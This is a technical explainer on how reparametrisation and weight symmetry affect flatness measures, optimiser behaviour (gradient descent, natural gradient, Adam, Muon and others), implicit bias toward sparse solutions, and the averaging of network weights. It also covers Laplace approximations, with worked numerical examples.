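Kristiadi and colleagues answered the argument about reparametrisation in 2023. A second derivative is a change in the loss per squared unit of a parameter, so it depends on the unit chosen. Measuring flatness with the ordinary Hessian $H$ assumes that a step of one unit in any weight has length 1. Kristiadi and colleagues make this assumption explicit as a metric $G$, a matrix that gives the lengths of small steps, and measure flatness with $G^{-1}H$. When $w_2$ becomes $v_2 = 10 w_2$, a step of one unit in $v_2$ has length 0.1, so its entry in $G$ is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The second derivative also shrinks by a factor of 100, so the ratio stays the same. The trace, determinant and eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ are invariant under every smooth relabelling.

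The same device makes the MAP estimate independent of the parametrisation. Dividing the density by $\sqrt{\det G}$ gives a density per unit of volume, with volume measured by the metric. In the example with $v = 1/w$, the estimate moved from 0.5 to 1.28. The metric that gives steps in $w$ their ordinary length has $\sqrt{\det G} = w^2$ in the $v$ coordinate. Dividing by this cancels the Jacobian factor, and the estimate is 0.5 again.

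But an analyst who started from $v$ and gave steps in $v$ their ordinary length would get 1.28 in both labellings. Both analysts' answers are now invariant, but they differ. Kristiadi and colleagues say that any metric gives invariance, and that researchers should stop preferring the Fisher information on the grounds of invariance alone. So a penalty on the weights also assumes a metric, and invariance does not determine which one.

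The purpose of the analysis can help in choosing a penalty. If the goal is to estimate the parameters themselves, Shoham and colleagues find that, under their calibration conditions and without a penalty, the expected squared error is proportional to the trace of $H^{-1}$, so sharp minima are *better*. If the goal is good predictions, they measure the distance between two parameter settings by how differently the corresponding models score on new data.

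The metric argument also does not apply to the pair (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because these are two points in the same labelling. With ordinary lengths, their traces are still 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues leave weight symmetry for future work.

### Invariant flatness since 2025

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains a network to have a low loss at the worst point within a small ball around its weights. A ball that is round in one parametrisation is generally not round in another. In *Monge SAM*, Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) define the ball with a metric derived from the shape of the loss surface, which makes the method reparametrisation invariant with about the same amount of computation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information instead, and credits Jang and colleagues with a 2022 Fisher-based measure that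 is also invariant to the rescaling of ReLU networks and can serve as a training penalty.

In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure only how unevenly curvature is spread over a layer's directions. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum and compute the entropy of the resulting fractions, so an even spread counts as flat. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 divides all its eigenvalues by 100 but leaves the fractions unchanged. They report that the measure correlates strongly with generalisation, and that a training method built on it was competitive with the best versions of SAM.

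However, this invariance does not extend to rescaling individual neurons. Suppose a layer's Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, which belong to different neurons. Rescaling only the first neuron by 10 changes the entries to 0.04 and 1, so their shares of the total go from 80% and 20% to about 4% and 96%.

A third approach treats all weight settings connected by symmetries as a single point and measures curvature in the resulting *quotient space*. In the toy network, that point has the label $c = w_1 w_2$, the loss is $\tfrac12(c-1)^2$, and the curvature is 1 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). This handles weight symmetry, but the curvature still depends on the label. Using $c^3$ instead would give a curvature of 1/9, so the quotient space needs a metric too.

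*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the natural choice of taking the metric from the network's outputs on the training examples. But with squared error and a perfect fit, the Hessian of the loss equals this metric up to a constant factor. Curvature relative to the metric is then the same for every perfect fit, in every direction that changes the outputs, so it cannot be used to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

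Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves results for any fixed choice of metric. If training by small random batches is stable near a perfect fit, the quotient flatness is at most $2B/\eta$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate (the size of each training step). The flatness limits how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the inputs, and under further assumptions about the data this limits the error on new examples. Miyagawa tested the first bound by training a small ReLU network with 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate. Eleven were stable, and all of them satisfied the bound.

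Dinh and colleagues had already warned that preprocessing the inputs, for instance by rescaling them, changes a model's sensitivity to them without changing any prediction.

Even a flatness measure free of all these defects might not predict generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They proved that flat solutions generalise for some data and architectures. For others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, though in some of these cases training methods that seek flatness still find solutions that generalise well.

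## Why does gradient descent depend on the parametrisation, and which optimisers do not?

Gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter. A derivative is a change in loss per unit of parameter, so changing the unit changes the step. This changes the path training takes and, when many models fit the data equally well, can also change the final model.

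### One step in two labellings

The loss $L = \tfrac12(u-1)^2$ is lowest at $u = 1$. At $u = 0.04$ its derivative is $u - 1 = -0.96$, so one gradient descent step of size $\eta = 0.1$ moves $u$ to 0.136.

We can also label the same models by a positive number $t$, where $u = t^2$. At the starting model, $t = 0.2$ and the chain rule gives the derivative $2t(u-1) = -0.384$, so one step moves $t$ to 0.2384, which is $u = 0.057$. The loss, the starting model and the step size are the same as before, but this step changes $u$ by less than a fifth as much as the step taken in $u$.

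In general, let $\theta$ be the old parameters, $\phi$ the new ones, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the old with respect to the new. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\phi L = J^\top \nabla_\theta L$, so a step in the new parameters is $\Delta\phi = -\eta J^\top \nabla_\theta L$. A small change $\Delta\phi$ changes the old parameters by about $J\Delta\phi$, and therefore

$$\Delta\theta \;\approx\; -\eta\, J J^\top\, \nabla_\theta L .$$

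To first order, gradient descent in the new parameters is thus gradient descent in the old ones with the gradient multiplied by $JJ^\top$, a matrix called a preconditioner. In the example, $J = 2t = 0.4$, so the preconditioner is 0.16 and the predicted move is 0.0154. The actual move is 0.0168 because $u = t^2$ is curved.

Rescaling a parameter changes a gradient descent step twice, and the two changes reinforce each other. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2018) gives the simplest case, in which doubling a parameter halves its derivative. The step in the new parameter is then half as large, and converting it back to the original parameter halves it again, so the model moves a quarter as far. In a Bayesian model average, by contrast, the Jacobian factor of the density cancels the change in width.

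Smaller steps do not remove the dependence. A hundred steps of size 0.001 take the model to $u = 0.1314$ when we work in $u$ and to $u = 0.0585$ when we work in $t$. The paths differ even in the limit of infinitely small steps, called *gradient flow*. They agree only when $JJ^\top$ is the identity matrix, as it is for shifts, rotations and reflections.

### The natural gradient

Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient method of 1998 measures the length of a step by how much the model changes. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models at $\theta$ and $\theta + d$ is about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ for small $d$, where $F$ is the Fisher information. The best step balances the fall in the loss against this cost, so it minimises

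$$\nabla L^\top d + \frac{1}{2\eta}\, d^\top F d , \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = -\eta\, F^{-1} \nabla L .$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse Fisher information. In the new parameters the Fisher information is $J^\top F J$ and the gradient is $J^\top \nabla_\theta L$, so the step is

$$\Delta\phi = -\eta\,(J^\top F J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla_\theta L = -\eta\, J^{-1} F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L .$$

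Multiplying by $J$ to return to the old parameters leaves $-\eta F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, the step that the method takes there.

The last multiplication treats the relabelling as linear, so the invariance is exact only in the limit of small steps. In the example, the loss is the negative log-likelihood (up to a constant) of observing 1 from a Gaussian with mean $u$ and variance 1. The Fisher information in $u$ is 1, so a step size of 0.1 again takes $u$ to 0.136. The Fisher information in $t$ is $(2t)^2 = 0.16$, so the natural gradient is $-0.384/0.16 = -2.4$. The same step size moves $t$ from 0.2 to 0.44, which gives $u = 0.194$. The two values of $u$ differ by 0.058, which is the square of the change in $t$.

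With a step size of 0.001, both parametrisations give 0.0410. After a hundred such steps they give 0.1314 and 0.1317, whereas ordinary gradient descent gave 0.1314 and 0.0585.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* bounds the gap for one step by a quantity that grows with the square of the step and with the curvature of the relabelling. The gap is zero for affine relabellings, which multiply the parameters by an invertible matrix and add a constant. The same analysis shows that any matrix that converts by the rule $F \mapsto J^\top F J$ can replace the Fisher information.

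Song and colleagues make larger steps more nearly invariant. A step along the shortest path between models, with length measured by the Fisher information, would be exactly invariant, but such paths take a lot of computation to find. They instead add a correction for the path's curvature. With a step of 0.01 in the example, the uncorrected method in $t$ goes 0.00058 past the value reached in $u$, and the corrected one stops 0.00007 short of it. At a step of 0.1 the correction is too large, and the method reaches 0.088 instead of 0.136. They report that their corrections sped up the training of deep networks and reinforcement learning agents.

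For a network with a million weights, the Fisher information has a trillion entries. It usually has no inverse, because some changes in the weights don't change the outputs. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* shows that a generalised inverse preserves the invariance for infinitely small steps. In practice, engineers add a small multiple of the identity matrix, called damping, without converting it between parametrisations, and this breaks the invariance. If we add 0.1 to the Fisher information in the example, $u$ initially moves at a rate of 0.87 in one parametrisation and 0.59 in the other, however small the steps.

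### Newton's method, K-FAC, Adam, Shampoo and Muon

Kristiadi and colleagues proposed transforming the metric along with the parameters so that flatness does not depend on the parametrisation. Doing the same in gradient flow makes it invariant with any preconditioner. Standard software does not transform the metric, so each optimiser is invariant only under the reparametrisations that its own update formula compensates for.

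Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. It is exactly invariant under affine relabellings, even with full steps, but a curved relabelling adds a term to the Hessian that depends on the gradient. In the example, a full Newton step in $u$ goes straight to the minimum at 1. In $t$ the added term makes the second derivative negative, $0.16 - 1.92 = -1.76$, so the step goes uphill to $u = 0.0003$.

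K-FAC makes the natural gradient practical to compute by approximating each layer's block of the Fisher information with two small matrices. One is computed from the layer's inputs ($A$) and the other from the gradients at its outputs ($S$). The step for a gradient matrix $G$ is proportional to $S^{-1} G A^{-1}$. If we multiply the layer's weight matrix on either side by an invertible matrix, the factors this introduces into $A$, $S$ and $G$ cancel. Kristiadi and colleagues note that such methods are invariant under a smaller class of reparametrisations than the full natural gradient.

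Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, only the sign of each gradient matters, so every weight moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) uses this sign-only rule as a stand-in for Adam.

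The sign rule ignores the scale of the gradient, but its step still depends on the parameter's units. If we replace a parameter with one twice as large, the sign rule moves the model half as far as before, and gradient descent moves it a quarter as far. Dividing the gradient by the average squared gradient, without taking the square root, would make the step invariant to rescaling single coordinates.

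Rotating the axes can also change the direction of the sign rule's step. Suppose two weights have gradient (2, 1). The sign rule moves both weights by the same amount. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, −0.71), and the rule moves the two new coordinates by equal and opposite amounts. In the original axes, this step changes only the first weight.

DePavia and colleagues showed that a small rotation of the data can change the kind of boundary Adam learns. They took a problem from Vasudeva and colleagues in which the best boundary between two classes of points in the plane is bent. Adam learns a bent boundary and gradient descent learns a straight one. When they rotated the data by $\pi/32$ radians, less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first layer's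 weights. Their theorem covers the sign rule with unlimited data and a simplified loss, and their simulations with Adam on finite samples agreed with it. Choosing the axes from the gradients before training restored the bent boundary at every angle they tried. Their analysis also extends to Shampoo and its relative SOAP.

Shampoo preconditions a layer's weight matrix from both sides, using its history of gradients. Muon takes the momentum, a running sum of past gradients, with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, sets all its singular values to 1, and steps along $-UV^\top$. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains that this is a steepest descent because, among all matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, $-UV^\top$ lowers the loss fastest to first order. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) stresses that Muon is not a second-order method, since it does not estimate a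 Hessian.

Rotating a weight matrix from either side rotates the singular vectors of its gradient without changing the singular values, so Muon's steps rotate with the weights. Doubling the scale of the weights halves the distance each step moves the model, as with Adam.

| Optimiser | Relabellings that leave its path unchanged at ordinary step sizes | Relabellings that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Rotations of all the weights together | Rescaling, curved maps |
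| Natural gradient, undamped | All affine maps | Curved maps, but only through the size of the step |
| Newton's method | All affine maps | Curved maps, even with tiny steps |
| K-FAC, undamped | Invertible matrices multiplying one layer's weights from either side | Maps that mix layers, curved maps |
| Shampoo, Muon | Rotations of a weight matrix from either side | Rescaling, curved maps |
| Adam | Reordering weights, flipping their signs | Rotations, rescaling, curved maps |

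Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested whether rotating the starting weights of nine optimisers simply rotates the whole run. The model is a matrix written as a product, $W = UV^\top$, and multiplying both factors by the same rotation is a weight symmetry because it leaves $W$ unchanged. The loss has the same formula in the rotated coordinates, so running an optimiser in them is the same as running it from a rotated start. Singh proves that a rule using only the current gradient $G$ passes the test for every rotation exactly when its step has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$, where the matrix $H$ depends only on $GG^\top$. Rules that apply a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient cannot have this form.

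Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step size pass the test. Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and the sign rule with momentum fail it. Singh then used all nine to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. With each optimiser at its best settings, those that pass had relative errors of at most 0.313 in every run, and the others had errors of at least 0.337. Moving Adam gradually towards a shared step size cut its error from 0.570 to 0.201.

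Rotation invariance alone does not explain the results. Shampoo with fixed damping did worse than Adam at four of five problem sizes, and another invariant rule had an error of 0.61. The sign rule with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the step size shrank slowly enough. Singh attributes the rest to how fast a rule grows small singular values relative to large ones.

The same symmetry occurs inside transformers, the networks behind language models, where an attention head's scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of networks that computed the same function at the start but had weights that differed by a rotation. Each pair stayed together under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the products differed by 56%.

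Momentum can break invariance even when the update rule for a single step is invariant. *Low-rank adapters* adjust a large model by adding a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to its weights. Replacing $B$ by $BS$ and $A$ by $S^{-1}A$, for any invertible $S$, leaves the product unchanged. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) considers two runs whose factors differ by an $S$ that varies from step to step. The second run's momentum is a sum of past gradients, each converted with the $S$ of its own step, so converting the first run's momentum with the current $S$ does not reproduce it.

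### When many solutions fit

If only one model minimises the loss, an optimiser that converges to the minimum finds that model from any starting point and under any parametrisation. With fewer observations than parameters, there are usually infinitely many perfect fits, and the one the optimiser reaches depends on its path.

Take a linear model with two coefficients and one observation, $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, and start from zero. Gradient descent on the coefficients moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (0.4, 0.8), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recovers the general rule that gradient descent on the coefficients ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. The sign rule, with tiny steps, raises both coefficients equally and ends at (0.667, 0.667),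 the perfect fit whose largest coefficient is smallest.

Now write each coefficient as a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, and start with $u_i = a$ and $v_i = 0$. Every coefficient still starts at zero, and the model can still express every pair of coefficients. Solving the gradient flow gives

$$\beta_i \;=\; \frac{a^2}{2}\,\sinh(2 x_i R), \qquad x = (1, 2),$$

where $R$ is the prediction error accumulated over training. At the end, $R$ takes whatever value makes the fit perfect.

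| Parametrisation | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients trained directly | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Products, $a = 10$ | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Products, $a = 1$ | 0.342 | 0.829 |
| Products, $a = 0.1$ | 0.049 | 0.975 |
| Products, $a = 0.01$ | 0.005 | 0.998 |

Runs that start from small values approach (0, 1), a sparse solution (one with few non-zero coefficients). It is also the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, or 1-norm. The difference comes from the preconditioner, which for a product is $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ and equals $\sqrt{4\beta_i^2 + a^4}$ throughout training. When $a$ is large, the preconditioner barely changes, and training behaves as it does on the coefficients themselves. When $a$ is small, a coefficient changes faster as it grows, so the one with the larger early gradient becomes much larger than the others before the error disappears.

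Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this transition for coefficients of the form $p_i^2 - q_i^2$. Since this equals $(p_i+q_i)(p_i-q_i)$, their model is the product model after a rotation and a rescaling. The starting scale can determine whether a model generalises. If only a few of $d$ coefficients are non-zero, the number of observations needed to generalise grows with the logarithm of $d$ for the 1-norm solution, but in proportion to $d$ for the smallest-squares solution.

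Their guarantee for the 1-norm requires exponentially small starting weights. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found the exact rate of convergence to the 1-norm solution, which is a power of the starting scale with an exponent that depends on the data. In the table, the error in $\beta_1$ is about $a/2$ once $a$ is small. In Matt and Stöger's noisy experiments, the exponent was close to zero, so models with two weights per coefficient approached the 1-norm solution slowly. Models with three or more weights per coefficient did better.

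Squared and absolute-value penalties correspond to Gaussian and Laplace priors, so the two ends of the table are the MAP estimates under those priors as the noise goes to zero, even though no one specified a prior.

Explicit weight decay on the two factors has a similar effect. For a fixed product, $\tfrac12(u^2 + v^2)$ is smallest when $|u| = |v|$, where it equals $|uv|$, so weight decay becomes a 1-norm (lasso) penalty on the coefficients. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that stopping early also acts like a lasso penalty. When training starts from tiny weights, the average of the coefficients over training so far minimises a lasso objective whose penalty is inversely proportional to the suitably rescaled training time. This result is exact under a condition on the lasso solutions, which held in 76% of 1,000 small random problems, and approximate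 otherwise.

### The equivalence with mirror descent

Mirror descent is an older method that uses a convex function $R$ of the parameters. It converts the parameters into the slopes of $R$, applies the gradient to those slopes, and converts back. With infinitely small steps it becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\beta) = -\nabla L(\beta) , \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\big(\nabla^2 R(\beta)\big)^{-1}\nabla L(\beta) .$$

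Gradient flow in other parameters has the same form with the preconditioner $JJ^\top$, so the two coincide if some convex $R$ satisfies $JJ^\top = (\nabla^2 R)^{-1}$ along the path. For the products it does:

$$R(\beta) = \frac12 \sum_i \int_0^{\beta_i} \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2z}{a^2}\right) dz .$$

Its second derivative is $1/\sqrt{4\beta_i^2 + a^4}$, the reciprocal of the preconditioner. The function itself is nearly a multiple of the sum of squares for large $a$ and of the 1-norm for tiny $a$.

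The form also explains why training minimises $R$. The gradient of $R$ starts at zero and changes only by multiples of $x = (1, 2)$, so it ends as a multiple of $x$. This is the condition for a minimum of $R$ among the perfect fits.

Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for *commuting* parametrisations, where following the gradient of one coefficient and then that of another leads to the same weights in either order. The product form commutes because no two coefficients share a weight. The matrix $J$ must also have full rank, which rules out starting with both factors at zero, where the gradient vanishes. Under these conditions and a further technical one, $R$ depends on the parametrisation and the starting weights but not on the loss or the data. Conversely, any smooth $R$ of this kind corresponds to gradient flow under some parametrisation.

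### Where the likeness to a prior ends

For some models no such $R$ exists. Li and colleagues prove that when a matrix is written as $UU^\top$, so that its entries share weights, gradient flow does not in general follow mirror descent for any $R$. We then cannot use mirror descent to describe which solutions gradient flow favours with a single penalty that, like a prior, is fixed before the data arrive.

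Even where a penalty exists, it can depend on the relative sizes of the initial weights. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied products of three or more weights as the starting scale goes to zero. Training minimises a 1-norm in which each coefficient has its own penalty factor, set by the proportions of the initial weights. With three weights per coefficient, tripling a coefficient's starting weights divides its penalty factor by three. In the example, where the factors were equal, doing this to $\beta_1$ switches the solution from (0, 1) to (2, 0), however small all the weights are. With two weights per coefficient, the proportions stop mattering in the limit.

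The learning rate, which has no counterpart in a prior, can matter too. *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) trained product models from a small initialisation on data with noisy labels, and found that the learning rate materially changed how the size of the solution grew with the number of observations.

A prior affects the answer even when the data determine a single best fit, because it balances fit against plausibility. Training to convergence without a penalty involves no such trade-off, and Matt and Stöger note that asking about implicit preference is meaningless when the equations have a unique solution.

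Finally, a training run gives one model rather than the distribution over models that a prior leads to. Suppose a Bayesian puts a Laplace prior of scale 1 on each coefficient and observes $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$ without noise. The most probable pair $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ is (0, 1), which training from tiny weights approaches. The posterior mean is (0.58, 0.71), so the Bayesian's average predictions use both coefficients.

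## What goes wrong when many weight settings give the same function?

Because of weight symmetry, nearly every weight setting of a neural network has a vast number of equivalents that compute the same function. These equivalents don't harm the exact Bayesian model average, but they cause problems for two popular shortcuts: averaging the weights of several networks, and replacing the posterior with a Gaussian around one trained network.

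### Where equivalent weights come from

The neurons within a layer are interchangeable, so a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each has about $10^{474}$ equivalent orderings. These copies are isolated points, usually far apart in weight space. According to *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen worked out a theory of neuron exchanges and sign flips in 1993. They, and Kurkova and Kainen a year later, pointed out that a large network has a huge number of copies of its best weights. These copies may help explain why training runs from different starting points produce networks that behave almost alike.

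Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights produces a continuous curve of settings that give the same function. In the two-weight network $w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, the positive settings with $w_1 w_2 = 4$ form one branch of a hyperbola, and they all give a function with slope 4 for positive $x$. In a ReLU network with 300 hidden neurons, the equivalent settings generally form 300-dimensional surfaces.

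Some weight settings give the same outputs on the training data but compute different functions. Take the line $f(x) = a + bx$ and a single training input, $x = 2$. Raising $a$ by $2t$ and lowering $b$ by $t$ leaves the output at 2 unchanged for every $t$, but it lowers the output at $x = 5$ by $3t$. Roy and colleagues study these data-dependent symmetries together with the exact ones. They group settings that are connected by a continuous path along which the outputs on the training inputs stay the same. If a network has $D$ weights and $O$ outputs, then $N$ training examples impose $NO$ conditions. When $D$ is larger than $NO$, this generally leaves $D - NO$ directions in which the weights can change without affecting those outputs, and more data leave fewer such directions.

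### Why the exact average is safe

Suppose the two-weight network has only five possible settings. Three of them, (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), have slope 4, and the other two, (1, 2) and (2, 1), have slope 2. Each has prior probability 1/5, and the data have likelihood 0.6 under slope 4 and 0.2 under slope 2. Averaging the slope over the five settings gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.6 \times 4 + 2 \times 0.2 \times 2}{3 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.2} = 3.64 .$$

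Averaging over the two functions, with prior probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, gives the same number because the duplicates' probabilities add up. The posterior mean of each weight is 2.18, but a network with both weights at that value has slope 4.76, steeper than any on the list.

In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024) write a neural network's posterior as a mixture that gives equal weight to every copy made by reordering the hidden neurons. All neurons in a hidden layer therefore have the same posterior distribution for their incoming weights, and so the same mean. This means the posterior mean of the weights describes a network whose hidden neurons are identical within each layer, whatever the data. If the neurons are tanh units, sign flips also make every mean weight in the hidden layers zero.

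Among rescaled settings that give the same function, a Gaussian prior favours those with smaller weights. Laurent and colleagues prove that every standard ReLU network has exactly one rescaled version with the smallest sum of squared weights, and they computed this version for many small networks, each with 392 parameters, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The trained networks consistently had larger sums than these minimal versions, even though training had included weight decay. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the noise of training on random batches, which is stronger than the pull of weight decay along the equivalent settings. Trained networks therefore still end up scattered over different equivalent settings.

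Weight settings that agree only on the training data give different functions, so they are not duplicates, and the exact average should include them all. In the example of the line, their disagreement at $x = 5$ is the Bayesian's uncertainty there.

### When the mean of the weights fails

The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give slope 4, but their mean, (2.5, 2.5), gives slope 6.25. Averaging the two networks' predictions gives the correct slope of 4.

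Averaging can do more damage when the two settings differ by a swap of neurons. The function $|x|$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so a network with two hidden neurons can compute it with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the function the same. The mean of the two settings has incoming weights (0, 0) and computes the zero function. At a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the straight line from one setting to the other, the network computes $|1 - 2\lambda|\,|x|$, so its error rises to a peak halfway and falls again. Researchers call such a rise a *barrier*, and call two networks *linearly mode connected* when the loss stays low along the whole line between them.

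Averaging can nevertheless work when the weights are close together. Let the settings $w_i$ have mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix $C$, and expand the output for a fixed input around $\bar w$, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$:

$$f(w_i) \approx f(\bar w) + g^\top (w_i - \bar w) + \tfrac12 (w_i - \bar w)^\top H\, (w_i - \bar w) .$$

Taking the mean over $i$ removes the middle term, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. This leaves

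$$\overline{f(w_i)} - f(\bar w) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, \mathrm{tr}(HC) .$$

The covariance scales with the square of the deviations, so bringing the networks ten times closer makes the gap a hundred times smaller. For the two-weight network with positive weights and input $x = 1$, the formula is exact, and the gap is the covariance of $w_1$ and $w_2$.

| Two settings | Their slopes | Mean of the slopes | Slope at the mean weights |
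|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 6.25 |
| (2, 2.1) and (2.1, 2) | 4.2 and 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2025 |
| (2, 2) and (2.2, 2.1) | 4 and 4.62 | 4.31 | 4.305 |

In the last row, the two networks' predictions differ by 0.62, yet the network with their averaged weights matches their mean prediction to within 0.005. When networks are close together, their predictions differ to first order in the spread of the weights, but averaging the weights introduces only a second-order error. One network with averaged weights can therefore nearly match the average prediction of several networks.

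ReLU networks have kinks, where the second derivative does not exist. If a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$ and two networks have $b = \delta$ and $b = -\delta$, the gap at $x = 0$ between their average output and the output of the network with averaged weights is $\delta/2$, which is first order in $\delta$. But the gap is nonzero only for inputs between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so its average over smoothly distributed inputs is again second order.

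### Weight averaging in practice

*Stochastic weight averaging*, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages the weights that one training run passes through, usually late in training. These settings are close together and their neurons are in the same order, so the expansion applies. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) likewise attributes the technique's better performance on new data partly to low-loss connections between solutions.

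A *model soup* averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network. The copies inherit its neuron order and usually stay close to its weights. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging such networks works well but that merging independently trained ones remains challenging. Sharing a starting point does not guarantee that averaging will work. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that training paths from identical starting weights are highly sensitive to small changes, so it matters when the copies separate. It also warns that two networks with similar internal outputs may still have a loss barrier between them because of weight symmetries.

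For networks trained from different starting weights, *neuron matching* reorders one network's neurons before averaging. An algorithm can look for the order that brings the two networks' weights closest together, or the order in which corresponding neurons respond most similarly to the same inputs. In the $|x|$ example, either approach swaps the second network's neurons back, so the average is again $|x|$. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, after a suitable reordering, most networks that ordinary training finds have no barrier between them. With three or more networks, the orders must also be consistent, so that matching A to B, B to C and C back to A returns every neuron to its place. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2024 method that enforces this consistency.

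Merging is attractive because a merged network needs no more memory and computation than a single network, whereas an ensemble of ten needs ten times as much. *Model Merging* (2026) still calls the exchange of neurons a primary obstacle to merging independently trained networks.

Matching the order of neurons does not correct differences in their scale. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) each have only one neuron, so reordering cannot help, but rescaling both to (2, 2) makes their average compute the same function as the originals. In November 2026 Deng and colleagues averaged independently trained ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no alignment, scaling only, reordering only, and both. Aligning both scale and order worked better than aligning either alone across the cases they examined.

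Width may make matching unnecessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without reordering and reach test accuracy comparable to that of the originals. A wide version of the $|x|$ network suggests one possible reason. Suppose it has $2n$ hidden neurons, half computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and half $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each with outgoing weight $1/n$. If two copies list their neurons in independent random orders, about half the positions pair a $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ neuron with a $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ neuron. The incoming weights cancel at those positions and are unchanged at the rest, so the average network computes about $|x|/2$. In a classifier, shrinking all the outputs equally would not change which class has the largest output, so accuracy would stay the same, but the classifier's confidence would change.

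### A Gaussian around one trained network

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat w$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, and $\alpha$ the inverse of the prior variance. The usual version for regression has the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} J^\top J + \alpha I\right)^{-1} .$$

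In *sampled Laplace*, the analyst draws weight settings from this Gaussian and averages the predictions of the resulting networks. For neural networks this is known to give many functions that do not even fit the training data. *Linearised Laplace* draws the same weights but puts them into a simplified network,

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, x) = f(\hat w, x) + J(x)\,(w - \hat w) ,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives at input $x$. It does much better, and Roy and colleagues set out to explain why an additional approximation should help.

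If a direction $v$ in weight space satisfies $Jv = 0$, the data term adds nothing to the Gaussian's precision along $v$, so the variance there is $1/\alpha$, as under the prior. This is harmless for the linearised network, because moving along $v$ does not change its training outputs. Moving along $v$ does change the real network's outputs, because the weight settings that give the same function lie on curves and $v$ is only tangent to them.

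Suppose the two-weight network has a standard normal prior on each weight, and the only observation is an output of 4 at $x = 1$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The MAP weights are very close to (2, 2), where the direction $v$ is (1, −1). Along $(2 + t,\, 2 - t)$, the network's slope is $4 - t^2$ while the linearised slope stays at 4, so the two differ by $t^2$.

| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation of the slope |
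|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.99 | 0.10 |
| Linearised Laplace | 3.99 | 0.10 |
| Sampled Laplace | 3.49 | 0.71 |

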